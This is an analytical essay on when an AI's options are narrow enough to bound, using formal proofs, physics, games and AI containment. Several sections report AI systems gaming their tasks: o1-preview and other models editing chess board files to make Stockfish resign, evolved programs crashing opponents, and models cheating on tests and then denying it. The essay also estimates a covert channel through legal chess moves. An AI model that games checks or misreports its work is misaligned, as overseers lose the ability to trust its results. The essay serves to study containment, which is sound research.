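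Papert was right about that, and the point also counts against enumerability. A chatbot has finitely many states and outputs, yet it acts in a domain that has no complete rules. Dreyfus was wrong about what machines can do, but his distinction between domains still holds. It groups Go with tic-tac-toe as a game with complete rules, and classes even a short conversation as nonformal.

### An AI that can only output proofs

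Proofs in formal mathematics separate the two parts of Yudkowsky's definition more sharply than Go does. His dialogue ends with an AI whose only output is a proof in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard set of axioms from which nearly all of mathematics can be derived. People choose the theorem beforehand, but nobody reads the proof. A checking program outputs 1 if the proof is valid or 0 if it is not, and then thermite destroys the checker. Even the speaker who rejected all the earlier proposals agrees that this one might work.

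A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. Proofs can be any length, so there are infinitely many, and no algorithm can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. The space of proofs is too large and irregular for anyone to search. But a checker can verify a proof mechanically, one step at a time. If the axioms are consistent and the checker works correctly, no agent can get a 1 for a statement that the axioms refute.

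The AI still has some freedom, because it can withhold a proof it has found. If people request proofs of ten provable theorems, it can choose among 2^10 = 1,024 patterns of answers. Each answer is one of two options, as with the unlabelled button, but here we know that a 1 requires a proof.

The critic in Yudkowsky's dialogue objects that the system is nearly useless, because the hard part of the critic's own research is thinking up the right theorems. An AI that suggested theorems would be more useful, but people would then read its suggestions and build on them. The critic worries that the AI might hide a trick in them, so the problem with text would return.

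In Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, Yudkowsky proposes giving at least a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence is cognitively uncontainable if its options are more complicated than the proof-only AI's. "More complicated" can't mean "more numerous" here, since the proof-only AI already has infinitely many proofs to choose from.

*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes a less restrictive version, in which an AI returns each answer with a proof that a machine can check. Users then get an answer they can act on, but the check covers only the property that the proof establishes, and the answer's other effects remain as uncertain as before.

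### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros are closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The hypothesis is that every zero, apart from those at the negative even numbers, has real part one half. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

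The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran many of the checks, reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. One checker accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds, using 64 processor threads. Checking the proof did not require anyone to anticipate it, understand its ideas or trust whatever had written it.

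People did have to understand the statement. Lean's version of the hypothesis is one short formula, and experts had carefully examined it in Mathlib, the community's library of mathematics. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, explains why this matters with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It claims that a^n + b^n never equals c^n for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3. A false statement has no proof, but a subtler mistake could produce a true statement that differs from the intended one.

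Other statements are much harder to examine. According to the Xena blog, the statement in a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI had released with Lean code, about 38 came with code that did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

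Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish proving a statement already written correctly in Lean from translating a whole mathematical text faithfully. The Riemann proof needed only the former. Faithful translation requires resolving the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical prose, which they argue is harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem no algorithm can solve. They also report that the Lean proof behind OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the argument in the written paper. A checker therefore guarantees only that the formal statement has been proved. Whether that statement means what people think it means is partly a question about everyday language, which Dreyfus put in the nonformal area.

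### A false proof that passed

The bound on a proof-only AI also assumes that the checker is correct. The makers of Lean advertise that its kernel, the small program that makes the final check of each proof, "guarantees absolute correctness". In July 2026 that claim turned out to be false for the version then in use.

The false proof concerned the Collatz conjecture. Starting with any positive whole number, you halve it if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add one. The conjecture is that repeating this always leads to 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that Lean accepted. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), traced the error to the way the kernel handled data types defined in terms of other data types. The kernel rewrote such definitions in a simpler form, and sometimes dropped part of a definition before checking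 that part. An invalid expression there could make the kernel accept a contradiction, from which anything can be proved, including that the Collatz conjecture is false.

A week-old version of the independent checker nanoda had also accepted the proof. Nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but an unrelated fault in that version let the hidden expression through. A newer version had already fixed the fault. Lean's developers released a fix for the kernel one hour after somebody reported the bug on 28 July.

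In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) saw the episode as evidence against relying on second checkers. Paulson knew of no case in which one had caught an error of this type that the main kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several such cases. A search with an AI specialised in cybersecurity had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. So a second checker seems worth having, provided it is up to date.

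Errors can also come from outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows Lean displaying a nonsensical short proof as checked because of a bug in a function that extracts pieces of text. The bug affected stable versions up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. That makes it more reassuring that the communities also exported the proof to an inert file and ran several separate checkers on it.

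One of those checkers, con-leche, comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false statement, provided that set theory is consistent. An AI wrote both the program and the proof, closely supervised by the programmer Joachim Breitner. But de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, warns that con-leche is not "bulletproof", because the software that turns its code into a running program may contain bugs. Breitner produced a second version in another programming language, reasoning that the same bug is very unlikely to occur in both.

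Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had asked it to. This is little evidence about how a much stronger agent would behave. Yudkowsky thinks we should expect such an agent to find the tiniest loophole in our reasoning. In the abstract domain of valid proofs, the bound is as firm as set theory. For an actual checker, it depends on further assumptions, but these are few enough for people to examine and improve each one.

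### Lead, gold and the air conditioner

Laws of nature can limit what an agent can do, just as the rules of a game can. Yudkowsky's example is that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals. A lead atom has 82 protons and a gold atom has 79. Chemical reactions rearrange electrons but leave the protons in place, so no sequence of reactions can turn lead into gold, however many possible sequences there are. Similarly, no sequence of moves can take a bishop to a square of the other colour.

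This bound rests on very precise observations of the rules of chemistry, and on physics, which explains where those rules come from. It applies only to chemistry, which matters because nuclear reactions can turn lead into gold. Medieval alchemists who believed that metals could be transmuted were right, although their chemical methods could not do it.

The air conditioner is the opposite case, because the observers did not know the mechanics. In another version of the example, Yudkowsky imagines asking someone from the tenth century how to cool a house. They could sensibly suggest building somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room, but they would not know how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature, or that electricity can drive a compressor.

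The tenth-century observer might have proposed a bound, perhaps that a house with no shade, water or ice can never be cooler than the air outside. This would have been false, even though it fit everything the observer had ever seen. We can now give a better bound. Any machine that pumps heat from a room at 25°C into outdoor air at 35°C needs at least one joule of work for about every 30 joules of heat it removes. But this applies only if the heat goes into the outdoor air. Some modern roof panels can stay cooler than the surrounding air in full sunshine without using power, because they radiate heat through the atmosphere into space.

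So a bound outside mathematics can fail because we do not know the mechanics, or because it covers only the routes we thought of. In either case we may feel as sure as we do about lead and gold.

We can sometimes bound what an AI could do in the real world without tracing every influence. A pebble thrown on Earth has a tiny gravitational effect on the Moon, but Yudkowsky thinks an AI could not use this because it could not isolate any effect it could control. He also suggests that our failure to see other civilisations is weak evidence about what is physically possible. Their absence would be harder to explain if a sufficiently advanced agent could travel to new places faster than light.

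### Is "known mechanics" too vague?

Yudkowsky's definition depends only on whether the known mechanics let us *easily* place bounds, and the general laws of physics don't let us do that for a text's effect on its reader. This answers the objection that "known mechanics" excludes nothing, since the laws of physics govern a reader's brain just as they govern a chemical reaction, and so in one sense we do know the mechanics that determine the effect. Dreyfus answered a similar argument about simulating the brain. He argued that we don't know the equations that describe it, and that solving them would take a prohibitive amount of time even if we did.

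This answer makes the criterion harder to apply, because even complete and simple rules may not yield the bound we want. In Conway's Game of Life, each cell on an infinite grid is alive or dead, and one short rule determines its next state from its eight neighbours. But no algorithm can decide, for every pair of patterns, whether one will ever arise from the other. The rule does provide a useful bound, since the effects of a change can spread by at most one cell per step. Similarly, we can work out from the rules of chess where a bishop can go, but not who should win. So it seems better to ask about particular outcomes than to label whole domains.

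The sceptic is right that richness is a matter of degree, and Yudkowsky already allows for this when he writes "to the extent that". Richness also depends on the agent. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) separates the complexity a domain has in itself from the complexity that depends on an agent's skills. It describes an underwater robot whose planning software, like its simulator, treated any change in the robot's perceptions as a real change in its surroundings. In the open sea, noise made the same situation look different from one moment to the next. Such a robot can get stuck making new plans, then freeze or drift off course. Its designers' knowledge of how the simulator worked did not carry over to the sea.

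Doctor and colleagues propose estimating a domain's complexity from its dimensionality, sparsity and diversity. These measures might help predict how difficult a new environment will be for a robot. They don't replace outcome bounds, because an unlabelled button would presumably score very low on all three, whatever pressing it does.

A more practical response to vagueness is to name the outcome that matters, give the argument against it and list what the argument assumes. Some of the examples then look like this:

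| Claim | Why it should hold | What could make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody wins a game of Go by more than 361 points on the board | Each point counts for at most one player | Different scoring rules |
| A checker never accepts a statement that the axioms refute | Every step must follow a fixed rule | Inconsistent axioms, or a faulty checker or computer |
| Nobody makes gold from lead with ordinary chemicals | Chemical reactions leave nuclei unchanged | A serious error in our physics |
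| No 100-token reply persuades its reader to do something disastrous | No general argument known | Unknown |

The claims near the top of the table are more secure than the last one, but the table gives no threshold for calling a domain rich. Yudkowsky asked whether the highest reasonable probability of having contained an AI in a software sandbox, with no rich output channel, is closer to 20 per cent or 80 per cent, but he did not answer. For now, he advised that we be conservative about what we call narrow and flag every argument that relies on a domain being narrow.

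People can at least test a bound when they know its assumptions. After the Collatz episode, Lean's developers looked for further bugs, added checkers and proved one of the checkers correct, and each step made the second claim in the table more secure. Nobody can do the same for the claim about the 100-token reply, even though the list of possible replies is complete, because nobody knows what an argument for that claim would have to assume about the reader.

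## When the game is played in the real world

The bounds on chess and Go hold within the rules, so they apply to a player only if the rules cover everything that player can do. The rules don't cover everything a physical player can do. For example, a player with only a king and a bishop left cannot give checkmate, but can still offer the opponent money to resign.

### What the formal game leaves out

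In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky imagines a universe that consists only of a chessboard and two players, with the rules of chess as its laws of physics. The players are "Cartesian", after Descartes's idea that the mind is separate from the physical world, so they can affect the board only by making moves. The rules make it impossible to take back a move or slip an extra queen onto the board, whereas in a real game they only forbid it. In logical Go, the 325 open points at move 37, plus the pass, were the complete list of options. A person playing in the real world could also have talked, left the room or knocked over the board.

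This is why Yudkowsky could rank real-world tic-tac-toe, despite its tiny board, above logical Go. Someone who judges richness by size might accept the ranking and say that real-world tic-tac-toe is the larger domain, because its state includes the players' brains. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. If each could only be on or off, the number of possible states would have about 26 billion digits.

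Almost every physical object has a vast number of possible states. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules, and if we record only whether each one is in the left or right half of its flask, there are far more arrangements than there are states of the brain. Yet we can easily bound the effect the air could have on a cup of water. The air's total thermal energy is about 250 joules, enough to warm the water by a quarter of a degree. The opponent's response is harder to bound, as is the response of a chatbot's reader, because we don't know the rules that govern it.

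### A dozen ways to win at chess

Arbital lists a dozen ways to win a real-world game of chess. A player could annoy the opponent, bribe them with candy or a promise to lose future games, switch pieces while they are looking away, or sabotage the cameras to make it look as if the opponent had cheated. Another way is to make a legal move that is likely to fool this particular opponent, but the value of that move depends on the opponent's psychology, which is not part of logical chess. The last entry is to achieve whatever the win was meant to achieve "via some entirely different path", which suggests that the list is incomplete.

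Most people would think of bribery, but fewer would think of another entry, in which a machine uses badly designed circuits as a radio to get onto a nearby wireless network.

Yudkowsky's general reason is that most real things are connected to many other real things, so a description of one part of the world usually leaves out something that can affect it. He concludes that almost all real-world domains are rich, or could be as far as we know. Because of that qualification, anyone who claims that a domain is narrow has the burden of proof.

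Entanglement alone doesn't make a domain rich, because many influences are as useless to an agent as a pebble's pull on the Moon. The argument holds only if an agent can use some influences that nobody listed. Researchers have recorded some cases of this in practice.

### Winning by crashing the opponent

In 1997, students in a graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row contest on an infinite board. Most of the programs searched ahead. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes one that instead evolved neural networks, keeping the most successful in a population and making altered copies of them. These networks could choose points extremely far away, and those that did so immediately won many games because the opposing programs expanded their stored board to include the distant point, ran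 out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

If a program used one byte for every square, storing a board large enough to include a stone 10,000 squares away both horizontally and vertically would take 100 megabytes, more memory than most personal computers had in 1997.

Lehman and colleagues call these moves "non-existent", but on an infinite board a distant empty square seems as legal as any other. In the logical game, such a move only wastes a turn. It won because the opponents were physical machines with limited memory. Nothing suggests that the networks represented memory or crashes, since the evolutionary process favoured whatever won.

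In another case from the same collection, a program scored higher the closer its output came to a target stored in text files. One candidate program deleted the files, and the test then gave every candidate a perfect score.

These cases show that such things happen, but not how often. The editors picked 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, and the account of the contest doesn't give the number of wins.

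### A radio in place of an oscillator

The idea of circuits acting as a radio comes from a real experiment. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. Each circuit had ten transistors on a board full of electronic switches. A computer set the switches, measured the physical circuit's behavior, and made new settings from those that scored best. The target was 25,000 cycles per second. Transistors hardly ever oscillate by chance, so Layzell also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get the process started.

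Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They had apparently amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial, and the signals were stable enough over each two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score.

Every candidate was a pattern of switch settings on a board Layzell had developed, so the options could be listed. But a list would have given no hint that some of the patterns were radios, and it would not have described the options fully. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. After the computer set the switches again, such a circuit worked with the iron on or off, but it failed if the computer set the same switches in a different order.

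In earlier experiments, some circuits had worked only while connected to the oscilloscope measuring them. The researchers also simulated an oscillator with all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuit, and the simulated version did not oscillate.

Bird and Layzell argue that no simulation could have produced the radio, because programmers have to decide in advance which influences can reach a simulated circuit. In that respect, a simulation is like a logical game. But a simulation follows the rules its programmers wrote, which may differ from the rules they intended. Lehman and colleagues describe simulated creatures that swam at unrealistic speeds by exploiting errors in the physics code.

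In his notes in *Rich domain*, Yudkowsky mentions the evolved radio alongside the remark that gravity makes everything interact with everything. The experiment supports a more modest claim, since all the outside influences that Bird and Layzell identified came from nearby people and equipment and were strong enough to measure with ordinary instruments.

### Chess with a command line

The evolved networks and circuits did not understand what they were exploiting, but a language model can read the files on a computer and reason about them. In early 2025, the AI safety group Palisade Research tested what such models would do in a chess game they had almost no chance of winning.

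According to TIME, the researchers told seven models to beat Stockfish, which was much stronger than any of them, and ran hundreds of trials with each between 10 January and 13 February. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) adds that the models played Black and entered their moves through a command line.

OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 per cent of trials and succeeded in 6 per cent. DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11 per cent and never succeeded. The other five models did not try unless the researchers gave them hints, and two of them, o1 and o3-mini, did not cheat at all. Some of the models that cheated got their moves from Stockfish itself, and others tampered with the game's files. In one game, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly", and changed the record of the pieces' positions, after which Stockfish resigned.

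Chess.com's *Sign Of Real Intelligence?* reports that models cheated more when the prompt described Stockfish as "powerful". GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never cheated at first, but did so more than two-thirds of the time after the prompt described Stockfish as exceptionally strong and immune to confusion.

Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told TIME that the percentages were approximate because companies change their models without telling users. The researchers left out preliminary tests in which o1-preview had cheated more often, because its rate later fell. They also thought they had underestimated R1, because heavy demand limited its reasoning time.

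*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises the claim that models such as o3 and R1 "often" cheat in this setting. It accepts "often" for o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games, but gives a figure of only 8 per cent for R1. TIME's account does not include o3. The paper also objects that much research of this kind describes behaviour without testing a hypothesis against a control condition.

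Another criticism is that the prompt did not forbid changing the files. A person with the same instructions might have taken access to them as a hint that the task tested lateral thinking.

These are good reasons not to infer much about the models' motives, but they matter less for the question of richness, which is about what a player can do. A player could change the record of the board, and some models found out how even though they were much too weak to win by playing chess.

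In a related experiment with a much smaller game, Malmqvist (2025), in *Winning at All Cost*, described a tic-tac-toe position to three models and asked what they would do. It was cross's turn and three squares were empty, but nought had two ways to complete a line, so every legal move lost. The table shows how often each model proposed editing the game's files.

| Instruction to the model | o1 | o3-mini | R1 |
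|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Aim to win | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Do anything to win | 28% | 62% | 36% |
| Be an evil player who aims to win | 11% | 75% | 48% |
| Always find a creative way to win | 63% | 80% | 81% |
| Never consider a losing move | 3% | 0% | 0% |

The "creative" prompt had the largest effect, averaging about 75 per cent, though Malmqvist's summary gives 77.3, which does not match the detailed results. Under the last instruction, the models chose to quit the game in 51 to 66 per cent of cases.

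No model changed anything, because the game existed only as text. The description also listed editing a file as an action, so the models did not have to discover it. This makes the experiment weak evidence about what a model would do with real files. It still illustrates how little the size of the board matters here, since without the file edit the game is small enough for a child to search in a minute.

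### Follow-ups in 2026

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) calls the chess and tic-tac-toe settings "toy" examples and tests models in eight others. In one, a model has to complete several written tasks, but the file for one task is empty. The checking program looks only at the format of the answers, so a model can pass by making up an answer for the empty one. All the models tested exploited flaws of this kind at least some of the time in most of the settings.

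They also compared four pairs of models before and after training that rewards successful reasoning. The trained models exploited flaws 32 to 170 per cent more often.

Telling a model not to use the particular exploit generally reduced the rate of cheating, in one setting to almost zero, but did not eliminate it, which suggests that unclear instructions explain only some of the cheating. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that in real use developers would probably not know every possible exploit, so they could not write such specific prohibitions. Nobody can tell whether a list of forbidden actions is complete, and Arbital's list of ways to win at chess has the same weakness.

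echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking* describes a small trial from September 2026, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used the opponent's chess engine to choose moves in three of ten games. With a 95-word agreement about honesty in the prompt, it did so in none of ten, and it lost all ten. Even if the agreement had no effect, three cheating runs out of twenty would all fall in the first group about one time in ten by chance, so the trial shows little on its own.

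Evidence from other tasks is mixed. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute tested had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. In December, Cawley (2026) covered a report, in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

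If that improvement is real, the models are behaving better. But that doesn't narrow their domain, because a model that leaves a file unchanged still has access to it.

### Who can assume that only the logical game matters?

A critic might reply that these are all flaws of implementation, and that chess as a logical game is still narrow. Better memory handling would have saved the five-in-a-row programs, a shielded room would have kept out the radio signals, and locked files would have protected the chess games.

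This is correct, but a bound on logical chess applies to an actual system only if that system can affect the world solely through legal moves. Whether that is so depends on software, wiring and people, so knowing the rules of chess doesn't establish it. Arbital makes the same point about tic-tac-toe, where a perfect player is containable only as long as it cannot, for example, turn its transistors into a radio, get onto the Internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent.

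A central difficulty in making an AI safe by restricting its options, according to Arbital's notes on question-answering AIs, is that the restrictions must make the domain narrow from the AI's perspective and the designers must know that they do. The notes add that a design relying on having found such a domain fails the "Omni Test", which requires that an AI remain safe even if it suddenly became all-knowing and all-powerful. That standard is very demanding, and a more practical one is to require the designers to point to features of the system that justify assuming the domain is narrow.

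AlphaGo's training and inputs covered nothing outside the game. The program chose only among legal moves, and a person placed its stones on the board. Its computers gave off heat and radio noise, as all computers do, but its training did not reward the effects of that noise.

Palisade could not have made the same assumption about its chess players, because the command line they used to enter moves also gave them access to the game's files. The table compares the systems on four features.

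| Feature | AlphaGo | Five-in-a-row network | Evolved circuit | Model with a command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it could output | A legal move | A point at almost any distance | An electrical signal | Commands to a computer |
| What its outputs acted on | A person who placed the stones | Programs that could run out of memory | Measuring equipment and nearby electronics | The game's files and other programs |
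| What its training rewarded | Predicting human moves and winning under the rules | Winning, including by forfeit | A strong signal near the target frequency | Success at many kinds of task |
| What information reached it | The state of the game | The board | Any electrical influence in the room | Text, including the contents of files |

The first two features determine which options the system has. Limiting a system's output to moves is not enough, since the five-in-a-row network output only moves and still caused a problem. Its designer would also have had to check what a very distant move could do to the programs that received it. A Go board is small enough that no legal move could cause the same problem.

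Training and information affect how likely a system is to find an option that its designers overlooked. The evolutionary methods found theirs by trying many candidates and keeping those that scored well, whereas o1-preview could work out a way to cheat during a single game. A more capable system would presumably need even less feedback. An argument for containment should therefore rest on the first two features if it has to hold as the system improves. Evidence that the present version has never found a way around the rules is much weaker support.

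Engineers can make a physical system behave more like a logical one. In ordinary digital chips, each group of transistors quickly drives its output to one of two levels, so small disturbances have little effect. But this depends on how people use the chip. Bird and Layzell describe an earlier experiment in which Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a corner of a standard digital chip to tell two tones apart. The circuit relied on a subtle analogue property of the chip that normal design rules would have ruled out, and it worked without the timing components a conventional design would need.

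The same language model could face something close to logical chess in one setting and a much richer domain in another. Suppose a filter accepts only a legal move in standard notation and discards everything else. With about 35 legal moves per turn, the model's choices over 40 turns could still carry about 205 bits, or roughly 13 tokens of text, to someone who knew the code. The filter could also contain a bug, as Lean's kernel did. But the designers could examine both possibilities. If the model had a command line instead, they would have to consider every file and program it could reach, and everything those could affect.

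## What chess can tell us about the limits of a stronger agent

Chess programs have been superhuman for nearly thirty years, so people often use chess as evidence about superhuman AI in general. They draw two opposite conclusions. Some argue that a superintelligence would be far from omnipotent, since even the best chess engines have clear limits. Others argue that we should expect to lose to it in any contest, just as a player can be sure that Stockfish will win without knowing how.

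### The argument that superintelligence is not omnipotence

The first conclusion rests on four premises.

1. AlphaZero is so good at chess that it would probably beat all the world's grandmasters working together.
2. Even so, it found no secret shortcut to winning, and experts can understand most of its moves.
3. It is superhuman only from a roughly equal start, and would lose to a grandmaster if it began without its queen.
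4. The laws of physics constrain a superintelligence much as the rules of chess constrain AlphaZero.

So a superintelligence would mostly do what we already do, only better, and a large enough disadvantage would defeat it.

Nobody has tested premise 1, but few people would doubt it. The evidence for premise 2 is that AlphaZero rediscovered openings people had played for centuries, and researchers found familiar concepts in its network, such as which side has more material. It also lost 24 of 1,200 games to Stockfish, which shows that it is imperfect, but Stockfish is superhuman too. Grandmasters had also been preparing their openings with engines for years before AlphaZero appeared, so the human theory it agreed with already came partly from engines.

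An adult can learn nothing from a perfect tic-tac-toe player, chess players learned a little from AlphaZero, and Go players learned more from AlphaGo, re-evaluating many inherited ideas. If this pattern continues in richer domains, we should expect bigger surprises from a superintelligence. Three games are weak evidence of a trend, but extrapolating from chess alone is no more reliable.

Premise 3 comes from a calculation. In the Elo system for rating chess players, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. AlphaZero's strength is around 3500, and the grandmaster Larry Kaufman has estimated that a pawn is worth about 200 rating points. If a queen is worth ten pawns, AlphaZero without its queen would play at about 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should score 99.7 per cent against it.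 A more direct test, which Kaufman helps to run, began in 2024.

### Chess with a missing piece

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on AlphaZero's methods. Versions of it play on the website Lichess with a piece missing from the start, a handicap that chess players call odds. The table gives results against strong players. A time limit of 3+2 gives the human three minutes for the game plus two seconds for each move.

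| Date | Opponent | Leela's handicap | Time limit | Score (Leela first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | Mostly 3+2 | 3–7 |
| Autumn 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15+10 | 15–3 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | Mostly 3+2 | 9.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60+30 | 3.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3+2 | 8.5–0.5 |
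| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3+2 | 14–2 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3+2 | 9.5–4.5 |
| November 2025 | Players rated 1900 to 2463 | Rook | 90+30 | 22–9 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen for a knight | 3+1 | 14–20 |

Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings and received the same handicap against Leela, but Navara won easily and Liang, who played nine months later, lost. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) attributes the difference to a new network, which replaced the ordinary one used against Navara. Marcogio9's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024) describes how the developers trained a network on games in which the original bot, a knight down, played an engine that imitates strong humans. The new version beat Lenderman 15–3 in an unofficial match. An earlier engine, Komodo Dragon, had scored only 7 points out of 21 against grandmasters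 with the same handicap and time limit.

The odds bots avoid exchanging pieces and try to keep the position complicated. Some players think this works only because humans fall for tricks. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, disagrees, arguing that against any opponent, being behind nine to eight is better than being behind five to four.

Thinking time matters about as much as material. Kaufman (2024), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, reports that before the match Benjamin had won one, drawn 14 and lost 62 games at knight odds with a limit of 10+3, a score of about 10 per cent. In the match, with roughly seven times as long to think, he scored 56 per cent. He won two games, Leela won one and five were drawn, according to Kaufman's report, which Blass (2025) quotes later in the same forum discussion. Eight games is a small sample, but the change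 is large.

Leela took only a second or two per move and ran on a graphics card shared with up to a dozen other games, so the scores are a minimum for what a program could achieve from these positions.

The queen-odds results partly support premise 3. Benjamin scored 94 per cent at 10+3, so a grandmaster can beat a superhuman engine that starts without its queen. But if Benjamin's rating of 2473 is accurate, that score implies a rating of about 2000 for the bot, some 500 points higher than the calculation predicted. Benjamin also had more practice against these bots than almost anyone, so most grandmasters would probably have done worse. In games with one minute per player, Leela scored 81 per cent at queen odds against opponents rated over 3000 on Lichess at that speed.

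Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that, with classical time limits, a fair opponent would be rated about 2600 at knight odds and 2400 at rook odds. The rule of 200 points per pawn, counting a knight as the usual three pawns and a rook as five, would give 2900 and 2500. So the rule overestimated the engine at knight odds and underestimated it at queen odds. Playing quickly on shared hardware might explain why the bot did worse than the rule predicted at knight odds, but it makes the queen-odds result more surprising.

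Even the people who built the bots were surprised by their results in rapid games at rook odds. The Jerusalem report says, "I don't think anyone imagined we would be crushing Grandmasters". Every human who won a rook-odds game there had an accuracy of at least 97 per cent, as measured by Stockfish, and some lost with over 90 per cent.

### Two stones at Go

In Go, the weaker player can receive a handicap by placing extra stones before the game starts. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a handicap of two stones. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that the organisers intended these terms to give both sides roughly equal chances.

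KataGo won the first game easily. 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, mentions an early move that Shin had not expected. Shin won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. Two stones are worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) puts Shin's initial lead in the third game at 18.5. So KataGo made up most of the deficit in the second game and less than half of it in the third.

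Shin won two of the three games, which was better than people in the Go world had expected, since KataGo had dominated earlier two-stone games against professionals. But the match does not establish that two stones are enough, because it was only three games long and Shin had far more time to think.

PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* also calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, more carefully limits the claim to official games. One of the researchers behind the ring attack had already beaten a KataGo bot after giving it a nine-stone head start. Shin, a much stronger player, needed a two-stone head start to win. The handicap needed for a fair game can therefore depend heavily on whether the weaker player knows about a particular weakness in the stronger player's game.

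### What a head start guarantees

The humans who did well against these programs tried to make the game simpler. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler lists five principles that Navara followed, including exchanging queens when possible and keeping the position quiet. Shin opened the second game with a long, well-studied sequence that settled a large part of the board early, and avoided fights in the third. Both players were trying to stay ahead until the position had few enough possibilities for them to calculate.

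Starting a queen ahead is presumably a forced win, although nobody has proved it. But a forced win requires correct play, and the bots win because people make mistakes. The match results therefore measure how often particular people make mistakes under particular time limits. The developers improved the bots' results by training them to provoke more mistakes.

A proof about what the pieces can do is much more durable than a match result. Leela's results at knight odds improved greatly within a year, but it still cannot move a bishop to a square of the other colour, whatever network it uses. Someone who concluded from Navara's win that a grandmaster is safe with an extra knight was soon wrong, even though the rules had not changed.

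The odds games also weaken the opposite conclusion, that we would be bound to lose to a superintelligence at anything. Whether a stronger player wins depends on the starting position and the clock as well as on skill. In most contests with a new AI system, humans would start out owning nearly all the factories, money and computers, which could be like having an extra queen. But it is hard to know how much skill such an advantage can offset. Even in chess, which has a rating system and millions of recorded games, the estimates were wrong by hundreds of points. We have no comparable ratings or records for contests over money or political influence.

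### Why the limits don't carry over

Yudkowsky's account of rich domains explains why the limits chess places on a stronger player may not apply elsewhere. We can rely on an extra queen because the rules fix what a queen can do and how the opponent might get another one. In a real-world contest, a superintelligence might be able to do things we had not counted as moves.

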